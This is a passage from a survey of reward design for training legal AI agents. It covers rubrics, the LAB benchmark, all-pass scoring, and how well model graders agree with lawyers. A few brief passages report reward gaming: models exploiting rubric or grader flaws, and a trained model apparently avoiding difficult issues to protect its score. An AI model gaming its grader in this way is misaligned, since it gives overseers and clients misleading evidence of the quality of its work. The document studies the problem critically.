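Their example is the US Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states. One way to establish this power is to show that an activity has a substantial effect on such commerce. They divide this question into five factors, such as whether the activity is economic and whether its link to commerce is too remote. The language model marks each factor as supporting the power, opposing it or neutral, and gives a reason. The checker confirms that the model has addressed all five factors in the right order and without contradiction, but it would accept worthless reasons. Every argument in the required form would therefore get the same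 reward, so GRPO could not favour the better ones.

Even the form that a checker requires of an argument can depend on a disputed reading of the law. Heydari and Leowald's checker would enforce the rule that if an activity is not economic, the other factors cannot make up for that. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), however, the Supreme Court said that it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity, so the checker could reject an argument that the Court left open.

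Rules that look mechanical can raise the same difficulty. Bae's study of Korean companies includes a contested eligibility rule, although Heydari and Leowald count such rules among the settled parts of law. A 2014 decree let companies that exceeded new size limits keep their status until 31 March 2018, and barred them from a separate three-year grace period. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles whether the bar ended on that date or was permanent. The companies' statements supported a permanent bar in 130 of the 189 cases where the answer made a difference. A program has to implement one reading, and would fail tests based on the other.

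Heydari and Leowald expect courts to settle more of these questions over time, but one case they cite shows that a settled answer may not last. An appeals court had ruled that a floating construction platform was not a vessel, and it treated that ruling as settling the same question about a dredge. The Supreme Court reversed in *Stewart v. Dutra Construction Co.* (2005) and held that the dredge was a vessel. A program that encoded the earlier precedent would have certified the wrong conclusion.

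A more modest design leaves the translation to people. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a hand-written Catala program for the part of Dutch insolvency law that lets creditors challenge transactions that harmed them. A language model supplies only the inputs that require judgment, using past court decisions. The program computes what follows from those inputs but cannot check whether they are correct.

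## Rubrics written by lawyers and scored by a language model

A Catala program can compute a deadline, but it cannot judge whether a memorandum deals well with an awkward precedent. A lawyer can, and she can list in advance what a good memorandum on the question must contain. A language model can then check an output against this list, called a rubric, one criterion at a time, and the share of criteria satisfied can serve as the reward. Once the lawyer has written the rubric, the model can apply it to thousands of outputs.

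### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculated the reward of an output like this:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each of the k criteria has a weight w and a value c, which is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as satisfied and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. RLVR is the special case of a single criterion that a program can check.

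The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are errors to avoid. A rubric for the memorandum on the tenant's deposit might look like this:

| Criterion | Category and weight | Memorandum A | Memorandum B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States when the statute requires a landlord to return a deposit | Essential, 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Considers whether the landlord may keep rent for the last two weeks | Essential, 1.0 | No | Yes |
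| Explains why a precedent with different facts still applies | Important, 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests a letter demanding the money | Optional, 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Does not promise that she will recover everything | Pitfall, 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

Both memoranda satisfy criteria worth 2.9 out of 3.9, so both score 0.74. A lawyer might well think A is worse, because it overlooks the landlord's best argument, but nothing in the method determines the weights. An output also earns the pitfall criterion's weight by avoiding an error, so a blank page would score 0.9/3.9, or 0.23.

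Gunjal and colleagues also tried overall scoring, in which the grader reads the whole rubric, with the category of each criterion, and gives the output a single rating from 1 to 10. This removes the need to choose numerical weights, but it also hides how the grader arrived at its rating. Overall scoring did slightly better in these experiments, although separate scoring seems better suited to GRPO, since scoring each criterion in a long rubric can distinguish between outputs that would all get a 7 overall.

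The experiments were in medicine and science. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. The table compares training methods using about 3,500 medical prompts for training and 1,000 others for scoring. All three rubric methods used overall scoring.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
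| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model worked about as well as the doctors' when the model had a good answer to work from. Without one, its rubrics were hardly better than a plain comparison with a reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", also did worse than rubrics written for individual prompts. An expert therefore has to write either the rubric for each prompt or the answer that the model bases its rubric on.

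GPT-4o-mini also graded the main medical test, so some of the improvement may reflect its grading biases. But the science models also improved on multiple-choice questions, where grading bias has little effect.

### Problems hidden in a folder of documents

Harvey, a company that sells AI systems to law firms, has published a collection of legal rubrics called LAB (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). It contains 1,251 tasks from 24 areas of practice and 74,990 criteria, or about 60 per task. Each task starts with a folder of documents about a client's case and an instruction of about fifty words, like one a law firm partner would give a junior colleague. The model works as an agent, using software tools to open, search and write files over many steps, and has to produce a document that a lawyer could review.

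One task concerns the $458 million purchase of a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions. Some contracts have a change-of-control clause, which gives the other party new rights if the company gets a new owner. The agent has to find these clauses, assess the risk to the purchase and write a memorandum for the buyer's team and board. The folder contains eight important contracts and other documents, such as an annual report, that may be irrelevant.

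The people who built the task planted nine legal issues in these files. The rubric has 57 criteria, four to nine for each issue, covering the facts, the severity of the risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. An easy criterion requires the memorandum to state that an exclusive licence from a company called Pinnacle stops being exclusive after the purchase. Harder ones require it to add up the financial exposure and reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently.

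Because the builders chose the issues, they knew the answer before any model started work and did not have to wait for a missed problem to be discovered. A trainer can also measure how much an agent overlooked.

The same technique works for much larger folders. *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) describes synthetic collections for due diligence, the review of a company's records before someone buys it. One collection, for a fictional security company, has more than 3,500 documents and about 45 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. Some issues are clear from a single contract. Others consist of a missing file, such as proof that the company owns or rents its offices. The hardest require the agent to combine clues from several documents.

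### What planted issues cannot test

People who build a synthetic folder may create problems in it by accident. An agent that reports a genuine tenth issue in the Crestview files gets no credit for it, although in a real purchase that issue might be the most valuable finding in the memorandum.

Rubrics can also miss false alarms. Most of the criteria that Grupen and colleagues describe check whether something is present, so a memorandum that added ten imaginary risks might still satisfy all 57. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has its own version of the benchmark, LAB-AA, which gives an output full credit only if it also makes no important claim that the documents don't support. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* cites LAB-AA results in which OpenAI's legal system made an average of 0.03 such claims per task, while Claude Opus 5.5, the best model from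 another company on this measure, made 0.59.

A model working from a closed folder also can't get answers to follow-up questions. Pereyra explains that a real review leads to requests for more documents and interviews with the company's staff. The work includes deciding what to ask and adjusting the advice when an answer is surprising.

Planting an issue in the files settles what they contain, but not always how the law applies to them. The hardest example from the security company involves its risky view of copyleft licences, which can require a company to publish its own code if it builds on someone else's. Pereyra says that finding the problem requires "an opinionated view" of how the documents fit together under copyright law. Another competent lawyer could hold a different view, but the rubric will contain only one as its reference answer. The Crestview rubric likewise grades severity,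 and lawyers who find the same clause could disagree about how serious it is.

### Partial credit or all-pass

LAB counts a task as complete only if the output satisfies every criterion. Grupen and colleagues defend this all-pass scoring by arguing that a report with eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, since a missing risk could change the price or emerge after the purchase. The argument is strong for omissions, because a reader who knows that something is missing, but not what, has to search the folder again. It is weaker for formatting errors, or for a risk rated "high" in the memorandum when the rubric requires "critical". Either error fails the task, as a missed contract would, even though a supervising lawyer can correct it in a minute.

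Partial credit has the opposite weakness. If every criterion counts equally, a Crestview memorandum that omits an entire issue covered by six criteria gets the same 51 out of 57 as one that covers all nine issues but fails six criteria on minor points.

The same model looks very different under the two measures. The table shows results from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) as of 19 November. Vals AI ran 44 models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. The last column shows how many tasks each model would pass if every task had 60 criteria and failures on them were independent.

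| Model | Criteria passed | Tasks passed | Tasks passed if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.30% | 27.08% | 10% |
| Wonder Full | 96.13% | 23.33% | 9% |
| Muse Ember | 95.55% | 25.00% | 7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.25% | 4% |

Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, satisfies 96.3% of the criteria but passes only 27% of the tasks, because missing a single criterion fails the whole task. With 60 criteria per task, it misses an average of 2.2. If these failures were independent, it would pass only 0.963⁶⁰ of the tasks, or about 10%, so the failures must cluster, with many in some tasks and none in others.

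LAB's design makes it likely that failures cluster to some extent. An agent that never opens the Pinnacle contract will fail every criterion about it. If failures always came in whole issues and each task had nine issues, a model that found 96.3% of issues would pass 0.963⁹ of the tasks, or 71%. The real result lies between these extremes, which suggests that some failures are missed issues and others are isolated mistakes. Differences in difficulty and in the number of criteria per task also contribute.

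With 120 tasks, an all-pass score near 27% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so Gemini 4 Argon's lead over Meta's Muse Ember may be due to chance. Muse Ember passed more tasks than Wonder Full but satisfied fewer criteria.

### How small errors add up

All-pass scoring also magnifies the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model grader wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an output satisfies, at random. With partial credit, a perfect output would lose 1% of its score on average. With all-pass scoring and 60 criteria, it would have about a 45% chance of failing (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Some of the failures in the table are probably errors of this kind, though it's impossible to tell how many from the scores alone. Vals AI averaged the task pass rates from two graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which makes the result less dependent on one model but doesn't remove either model's errors.

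The opposite error, marking a failed criterion as met, is less likely to change the result for a bad output. An output that fails three criteria passes the task only if the grader misses all three failures. If the grader misses each failure independently 5% of the time, that happens about once in 8,000 cases. All-pass scoring therefore rarely accepts such outputs by chance, but it rejects a lot of good work.

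Rubrics contain errors too. Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no output could satisfy them, and it replaced a document that didn't match its task. The removed criteria were only about 0.2% of some 7,200, but if each was in a different task, they had made 14% of the benchmark impossible to pass. Some tasks also ask for a redline, a draft that marks every insertion and deletion. Vals AI found that the software that passed documents to the graders had lost those marks, so a correct redline could fail.

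When all-pass scoring is used as the training reward, every output gets 0 on a task the model never passes, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. Weak models therefore need partial credit, at least until they begin to pass some tasks.

### Training on LAB

A student project at Stanford University combined the two kinds of scoring. The students trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, with GRPO and this reward:

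R = 0.8 × share of criteria satisfied + 0.2 × all-pass

The all-pass term is 1 if the output satisfies every criterion and 0 otherwise. In a task with 57 criteria, each criterion satisfied adds 0.014 to the reward, except the last one to be satisfied, which adds 0.214, about fifteen times as much. The reward should therefore push a nearly perfect policy to satisfy the remaining criteria.

The students used 875 tasks for training and 188 for the final test, and kept similar tasks on the same side of the split. The share of criteria satisfied rose from 40.3% to 67.5% with GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning on successful work did not help, leaving the share at 39.9%. No version of the model passed any of the 188 test tasks, so the all-pass term probably had almost no effect. When that term is always 0, the reward is 0.8 times the share, and GRPO cancels the 0.8 when it divides by the standard deviation.

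The gain of 27 points is too large to be chance. But GPT-5.4-mini graded the outputs in both training and testing, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better legal work and how much from learning what this grader accepts.

The students also achieved a slightly higher score without training by writing a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. Their harness made the model classify each legal task, record its sources and repair its drafts. With it, the untrained model satisfied 69.1% of the criteria. The stronger GPT-5.5 did worse with the harness, falling from 85.5% to 75.6%. The harness seems to have helped the weaker model by adding steps that GPT-5.5 already took without it.

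Harvey ran a similar experiment with the research group of Baseten, a company that hosts AI models. According to Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research*, the same 9-billion-parameter model met 63.0% of criteria on held-out tasks after 40 steps of GRPO, up from 42.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the training outputs.

The trained model also made 67% fewer keyword searches, opened documents to read them instead, and read over 20% more text per task. Stronger models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 already worked this way. Nothing in the reward concerned reading, so the model apparently learned that reading whole documents satisfies more criteria. This is some of the best evidence that a rubric reward can teach a useful skill, because a model that had only learned to exploit the grader would not have needed to read more, and a lawyer reviewing a data room also has to read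 the contracts.

Harvey and Baseten produced their best-known result, a model with 27 billion parameters that they place among the leading commercial ones, through imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Teacher models with access to the rubric worked on each task until they produced a document that satisfied every criterion, and the smaller model learned to imitate their work. Using the rubric to filter examples avoids the problem of groups in which every output fails, but limits the model to what its teachers can do. The developers did not show the teachers the grader's comments on drafts that fell short, because the smaller model would then have learned to respond to a grader that is absent when lawyers use the model.

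The smaller model also learned to keep notes. Every few documents, it wrote a memo of the facts and open questions, which replaced the earlier text in its working memory. For commercial models without further training, note-taking raised the share of criteria satisfied by only 5 to 7 percentage points. But it multiplied the number of tasks passed by 2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 3.7 for GPT-5.5, because a small gain in criteria can complete many tasks when most of their criteria are already met.

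Harvey has since applied reinforcement learning to larger models. It trained a model with 122 billion parameters to direct the review of due diligence documents, which raised the share of criteria satisfied on 50 held-out document collections from 29.9% to 63.0%. With Applied Compute, which provides software for training models, Harvey trained the open model GLM-5.1. ZenML's *Post-Training a Frontier Legal AI Agent Through Full-Stack Optimization* reports that the trained model satisfied 91.3% of LAB's criteria, more than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Harvey also trained its own model, Tenet, starting from the open model Kimi K3. Fireworks, which provided the training software, reports that Tenet completes almost twice as many held-out tasks as Kimi K3 and does better on tests of other kinds of agent work. According to Harvey, the training did not weaken Tenet's knowledge of textbook law.

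These results are consistent, but they come from companies that sell the models or the training, and Harvey also designed the benchmark. Tenet was not among the 44 models on Vals AI's leaderboard in November. Harvey and Applied Compute warn that a capable model can exploit flaws in a rubric or grader, which a rising score would not reveal.

### Astra for Law

It is unclear whether OpenAI's legal system adds to the evidence for rubric rewards. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra for Law had earned full credit on 20.8% of the 120 tasks in LAB-AA, compared with 15.0% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the general model it runs on. On Harvey's original version of the test, the scores were 16.2% and 14.6%, a difference of about two tasks if that version also had 120 tasks.

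OpenAI describes Astra for Law as a configuration of the general model, with instructions for legal work and a search index of more than 310 million web addresses. The comparison therefore measures the effect of instructions and tools. A much larger gain came from the general model itself, as GPT-6 Astra had passed only 4.6% of the tasks in Harvey's version. OpenAI does not disclose what rewards it used to train GPT-6.2 Astra, or whether any came from legal rubrics, so the scores are not evidence for or against a particular way of training it.

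### Rubrics from court judgments

Writing 75,000 criteria takes a lot of expert work, even with software to generate the documents. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* avoids most of that work by having a language model extract rubrics from court judgments. Its dataset, LEGIT, covers 24,406 civil and administrative cases from Korean district courts. It excludes cases in which judges have discretion over the result, such as those that award damages for pain and suffering.

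In one case, a man died with a rice cake in his mouth, and his beneficiaries claimed 54 million won from an insurer. The policy covered only sudden, fortuitous and external accidents. The court accepted that the death was sudden and fortuitous, but found insufficient proof that he had choked, and dismissed the claim. LEGIT represents this case as a tree, with the claim at the top, the insurer's duty to pay below it, and the two disputed facts below that. Each issue includes the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion.

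For a case with N issues below the top one, the score is

5 if the final order is right + 2/N per issue covered + 3/N per issue covered with the right conclusion

Here N is 3. An output that gets everything right scores 10. One that correctly predicts dismissal without discussing any issue scores 5. One that discusses all three issues, but wrongly concludes that the man choked and so orders the insurer to pay, gets 2 points for coverage and 1 for its one correct conclusion, for a total of 3, which is less than the bare prediction scores.

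Two groups of Korean lawyers used this scheme to grade outputs for 44 cases. Their scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Lawyers usually agree much less when they grade whole essays, but this task was narrower because they only had to decide whether an output covered an issue and reached the court's conclusion, not whether the court was right.

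The researchers then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO. A different model graded the final test, so the gain does not come merely from learning what the training grader scores highly. The table compares the result with an untrained model that received the statutes and precedents cited in the judgment.

| | Maximum | Untrained | After GRPO | Untrained, with the court's citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
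| Final order | 5 | 1.82 | 2.61 | 1.94 |
| Issues covered | 2 | 1.19 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| Conclusions on issues | 3 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.24 |
| Total | 10 | 4.02 | 4.81 | 4.63 |

After training, the model predicted 52% of final orders correctly, up from 36%, but covered fewer issues. The likely reason is the 5 points for the final order. Covering an issue never loses points directly, but a mistake on it could lead the model to the wrong order. GPT-4.1 was right about a larger issue 58% of the time when it skipped all the smaller issues within it, but only 34% of the time when it got some of them wrong. The trained model may therefore have learned to avoid difficult issues. All-pass scoring would have penalized these omissions, which are bad for a client because the difficult issue may be the one that decides the case.

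Rewarding the issues was still better than ignoring them, since the model trained on the final order alone reached a total of only 4.31.

The judgments also limit what the rubrics can measure. An output gets no credit for a sound argument that the judgment leaves out, and LEGIT does not grade citations. The researchers found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that supported the same rule about fraudulent transfers, but each judgment cited only one or two. A rubric based on one judgment's citations would have marked citations to most of these decisions as wrong.

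### Style, elements and reasoning

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) replaced rubrics for single tasks with one scheme for Chinese legal writing in general. Legal experts helped divide quality into three dimensions, each with its own reward.

The **Style** reward compares an output with 1,000 real judgments. A program measures the output's legal terms, subjective words, conjunctions, sentence lengths and common word sequences, and the reward falls as these differ more from what is usual in those judgments. This is more sensible than Sahoo and Shenk's reward for jargon, because unusually long sentences or too many conjunctions lower the score. But an output can match the style of a judgment and still be wrong about the law.

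**Element** covers the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision. A model grader scores each from 0 to 1 without a reference answer, and the reward is the average score.

**Chain** covers whether the reasoning steps are in order, complete, correct and free of repetition. A program checks the steps if the task prescribes particular ones, and a model grader checks them otherwise.

Cai and colleagues found that these scores often tied, which is a problem for GRPO. They therefore had five models answer each question, formed pairs of answers with different rubric scores, and trained reward models on the pairs. These models, called LexRM, give each answer a number R, and training adjusts them so that

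probability that answer A is better than answer B = σ(R(A) − R(B))

matches the rubric's preferences. Here σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is a continuous score, so even two answers with equal rubric scores will usually get different rewards. Whether the difference reflects quality is another matter, because the rubric supplied no preference between them.

The researchers first trained the policy, Qwen3-8B, to imitate worked answers, and then trained it with GRPO, separately for each dimension. For comparison, they also used rewards based on reference answers, such as ROUGE for style.

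| Test | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO, reference answers | GRPO, LexRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, out of 10 | 3.08 | 7.32 | 8.43 | 8.54 |
| Element, average of five tasks | 57.78 | 60.62 | 60.86 | 66.66 |
| Chain, overall score out of 100 | 53.55 | 55.99 | 55.29 | 56.40 |

The Element result is the most impressive because the policy became more accurate on tests with reference answers, even though LexRM scored its outputs without them. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 56.7% on prison terms and from 81.8% to 89.8% on financial calculations. For style, LexRM was barely better than ROUGE.

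The Chain result is closest to what a memorandum requires, and its gain over imitation was only 0.4 points. Scores for the court's decision rose from 36.1 to 38.5, but scores for identifying the dispute fell from 39.0 to 37.3. With 1,000 test cases and a single run, an overall gain this small could be due to chance.

The legal scheme's contribution is also unclear. Cai and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of five answers to the Element tasks, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose model, averaged 68.0 to LexRM's 66.3. LexRM's score is respectable, since Skywork was trained on far more data. But the GRPO comparison did not include Skywork, which might have trained the policy equally well without any legal rubric.

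## How well language models grade legal work

LexRM is a better source of legal rewards than a general reward model such as Skywork only if it more often prefers the answer a lawyer would. Researchers test a grader by having it and a group of experts grade the same work, then comparing their grades. The task may be to choose between two answers, score each one, or judge an answer on each criterion of a rubric. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how well random guessing would score and how well the experts agree with each other.

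### Agreement and chance

Suppose experts accept 72% of a set of answers. A grader that accepts everything unread will agree with them 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two graders would reach if each kept its usual share of acceptances but picked the answers at random. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of question answering based on statutes, compares a model grader's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with those of people:

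| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader and the people agree on 88.3% of the answers. The grader accepts 62.1% overall and the people 72.0%, so by chance both would accept 44.7% (0.621 × 0.72) and both would reject 10.6%. Chance agreement is therefore 55.3%, and kappa is 0.330/0.447, or 0.74. Two of the researchers rated the answers independently and reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other, so a better grader was possible. The grader was too strict, rejecting 15% of the answers that people accepted, some of which were correct but lacked detail, and accepting only 3% of those that people rejected.

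Some qualities are too vague for any grader to match experts closely. For *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), legal experts rated 50 simulated mediations. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.613 on the risk of a lawsuit but only 0.344 on the parties' satisfaction. On satisfaction, language models' kappa with the experts ranged from 0.229 to 0.358, so the best model agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with each other.

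Graders can also agree with each other without being right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three models graded analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other much more (an alpha of 0.41) than the people did (0.09), but the models' scores correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). The researchers conclude that the models share a scoring pattern that differs from people's, and warn against substituting them for human graders.

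The warning is sound, but the human graders' average score was a poor standard. If each grader has a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23 under the Spearman-Brown formula. Even a perfect grader would correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23.

### Single criteria in American legal research

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on common-law work. American attorneys wrote 413 research questions with an average of 9.4 criteria each. To choose a grader, the researchers had three attorneys and three models mark 45 model-written answers on a total of 341 criteria, and used the attorneys' majority verdict as the reference.

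| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4% | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% |
| Attorneys with each other | 83.4% | 0.644 | – | – |

The table favors the models, all three of which score higher than the attorneys. It compares each model with a majority of three attorneys but each attorney with only one colleague, whose verdict is less reliable than a majority's. A fairer comparison would use each model's agreement with individual attorneys. Pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, so all three must have agreed on about 75% of the criteria and split two to one on the rest. If GPT-5.4 sided with the majority in at least half of the split cases, it agreed with an individual attorney on 79% to 87% of the criteria. So it was probably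 about as reliable as a fourth attorney, which is still a strong result.

GPT-5.4's errors matter more under the all-pass scoring that Drozdov and colleagues use, where an answer must meet every criterion to pass. GPT-5.4 rejected about 10% of the criteria that the majority accepted. If such errors were independent, a perfect answer with nine criteria would have only a 38% chance of passing (0.897⁹). In the study, however, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on whether the whole answer passed in 86.7% of cases, close to the attorneys' own 87.9%. Agreement would probably be lower on nearly perfect answers, which training is supposed to produce.

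The attorneys included a question only if its answer was objective enough for them to agree on. Drozdov and colleagues left out strategy, negotiation and advice under uncertainty, so the result is little evidence of how well models grade such work.

### Grades for whole exam answers

Al Zubaer and colleagues had 27 language models grade 16 answers to the German pigeon examination and 71 answers to a criminal law assignment. Each model graded every answer three times. The researchers varied how much information the models received, and GPT-5 did best. The table shows its quadratic weighted kappa with the expert's grades:

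| GPT-5 received | Public law (pigeons) | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| A general instruction only | 0.576 | 0.309 |
| Detailed instructions and a sample solution | 0.793 | 0.392 |
| Detailed instructions and a rubric | 0.846 | 0.557 |
| All of these | 0.911 | 0.599 |

A rubric helped more than a sample solution, although the sample solution was more detailed. This is probably because a rubric includes the number of points each part is worth, which a grader would otherwise have to guess.

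The 0.911 equals the agreement between the instructor and the assistants who used his scheme. Even so, GPT-5 matched the instructor's grade exactly in only 29% of cases and was off by two points or more in 33%. Most of its wrong grades were too generous. The sample was only 16 answers, and Al Zubaer and colleagues call the result preliminary.

In criminal law, GPT-5's grade differed from the expert's by at least two points in 58% of cases. Agreement could be lower here because the answers, which students had months to write, were long, or because a legal expert who had not set the assignment wrote the rubric afterward. There is no comparable figure for human graders, so we can't tell how far GPT-5 fell short of one.

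The choice of model mattered as much as the instructions. With full information, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to GPT-5, scoring 0.884 and 0.565, but GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1, scored only 0.361 and 0.086. A trainer who replaces a grader with its next version therefore has to test the new one. Extra training on legal text did not help, as the legal model Saul-54B never exceeded 0.158 in public law. Combining graders did help. Taking the median grade from three large open models scored 0.881 in public law, compared with 0.790 for the best of the three alone.

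Results on American exams are similar. Al Zubaer and colleagues describe a study by Kevin Cope and others (2025), in which GPT-5 graded 205 answers from four law school exams. Its grades correlated with the professors' grades at up to 0.93 with a detailed rubric and up to 0.80 without one.

Graders' scores can correlate highly even when some graders are stricter than others. In *LEXam* (2025), a collection of Swiss law exams, three legal experts each scored the same 50 answers. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of only 0.49, a measure that falls when one grader is consistently harsher than the others. For GRPO, the correlation matters more, because deducting two points from every output leaves the advantages unchanged. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the same harshness could make every output fail.

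### Answers that language models wrote

Students wrote the answers in the German and American exam studies, whereas in training a grader reads only a language model's outputs. Nagl and colleagues found that this difference may matter. On average, the grading model's marks for their German solutions differed from the human reviewers' mean by only 0.01 points out of 100. But large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so they also used a replacement test, which checks for each reviewer whether the grading model's marks fit the other evidence at least as well as that reviewer's marks do.

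GPT-5.4-mini could replace 60% of the reviewers when grading solutions written by people, but none when grading solutions written by language models. The correlation between its judgments and the reviewers' on whether a result was correct also fell, from 0.76 to 0.62. Perhaps model-written solutions are all so fluent and orderly that the weak ones don't look weak. Because there were only five reviewers, Nagl and colleagues treat the difference as tentative.

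Other evidence is more encouraging. *LEXam* compared the combined score of several model graders with the scores of three experts. In 34 to 37 of 50 cases, depending on which expert was left out, the combined score was closer to the average of the other two experts than the left-out expert's score was. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) tested graders on outputs from the model being trained, Qwen3-8B. Three legal experts rated the sentencing factors it had extracted from 200 cases on a scale from 1 to 10. Of the graders tested, Qwen3-32B agreed most with the experts, nearly as much as they agreed with each other, and the researchers used it to supply rewards. However, extracted factors are easier to grade than legal arguments because the grader can compare each factor with the case file.

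### Consultations, case analyses and court documents

*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on a wider range of work. Its 850 questions and roughly 12,500 rubric criteria are all based on Chinese law. In 60 of the questions, a client gives a confused account that leaves out important facts, and the model has to ask for them. It earns three points for a decisive question, such as whether a loan note has a particular person's signature. Another 750 questions require a case analysis, and 40 require a court document. In some of the analyses, a step earns points only if it comes in the right order. For example, a model must show that copyright protects an image before discussing infringement, so the grader has to check the order of the steps as well as whether they are present.

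Shi and colleagues sampled at least 10% of the questions in each area of law and had three legal experts grade each response. The table shows the correlation between the experts' scores and those of three model graders:

| Grader | Case analysis | Court documents | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.814 | 0.710 | 0.469 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.614 | 0.749 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 0.809 | 0.715 | 0.861 |

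Each grader was best at a different kind of task. Someone who tested them only on case analysis might have picked GPT-5.1, which did badly on consultations. Shi and colleagues chose Gemini, the most consistent of the three. But 10% of the consultations is six questions and 10% of the document tasks is four, so some differences may come from very few questions. The correlations are also hard to interpret without knowing how closely the experts agreed.

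### Choosing the better of two answers

A reward model has to prefer the better of two answers, and Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, tested this ability directly. Their collection contains 1,331 pairs of answers to questions on Chinese law, at five levels:

| Level | Pairs | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | Recite an article of a statute |
| Understanding | 228 | Extract a timeline from a case file |
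| Analysis | 377 | Identify the issues in dispute |
| Decision | 296 | Predict a prison term |
| Writing | 124 | Draft an indictment |

About 30 language models wrote the answers. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. A program scored the answers in 182 of the pairs, for example by deducting a point for each month a predicted prison term was off. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the answers in the other 1,149 pairs against the rubric. The researchers formed pairs in which the better answer scored at least 10% higher and ranked in the top half. One of five master's students in law then compared the two answers, and the researchers kept the pair only if the student preferred the higher-scoring one.

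One question concerns a company that will not pay a fine of 70,000 yuan. The preferred answer states that the authority can add 3% of the fine per day, up to the amount of the fine. The rejected answer mentions only "a specified proportion".

The table shows how often some of the graders chose the preferred answer. Random guessing would score 50%. The general models were prompted to grade, without any training as graders.

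| Grader | All | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, general | 86.9 | 91.8 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.5, general | 83.7 | 93.0 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 73.0 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM, reward model | 78.3 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reward model | 78.1 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 72.6 |
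| Qwen3-8B, general | 75.7 | 76.5 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 |
| LegalOne-8B, legal | 74.7 | 83.5 | 65.8 | 80.1 | 73.8 | 54.8 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are currently the best legal graders and that existing reward models transfer poorly to law. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 86.85%, so the first conclusion is well supported. The second is less certain because every reward model they tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The two best reward models beat Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, by about 2.5 points. Much of Claude's lead may therefore come from its size and general ability.

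Legal training gave LegalOne-8B better knowledge than Qwen3-8B but didn't make it a better grader overall. It scored 54.8% on the writing task, hardly better than guessing. General models also differed on this task. Qwen3-235B scored 80.7%, while the newer and larger Qwen3.5-397B scored 65.7%. Each of these scores is based on 124 pairs and has a standard error of about four points.

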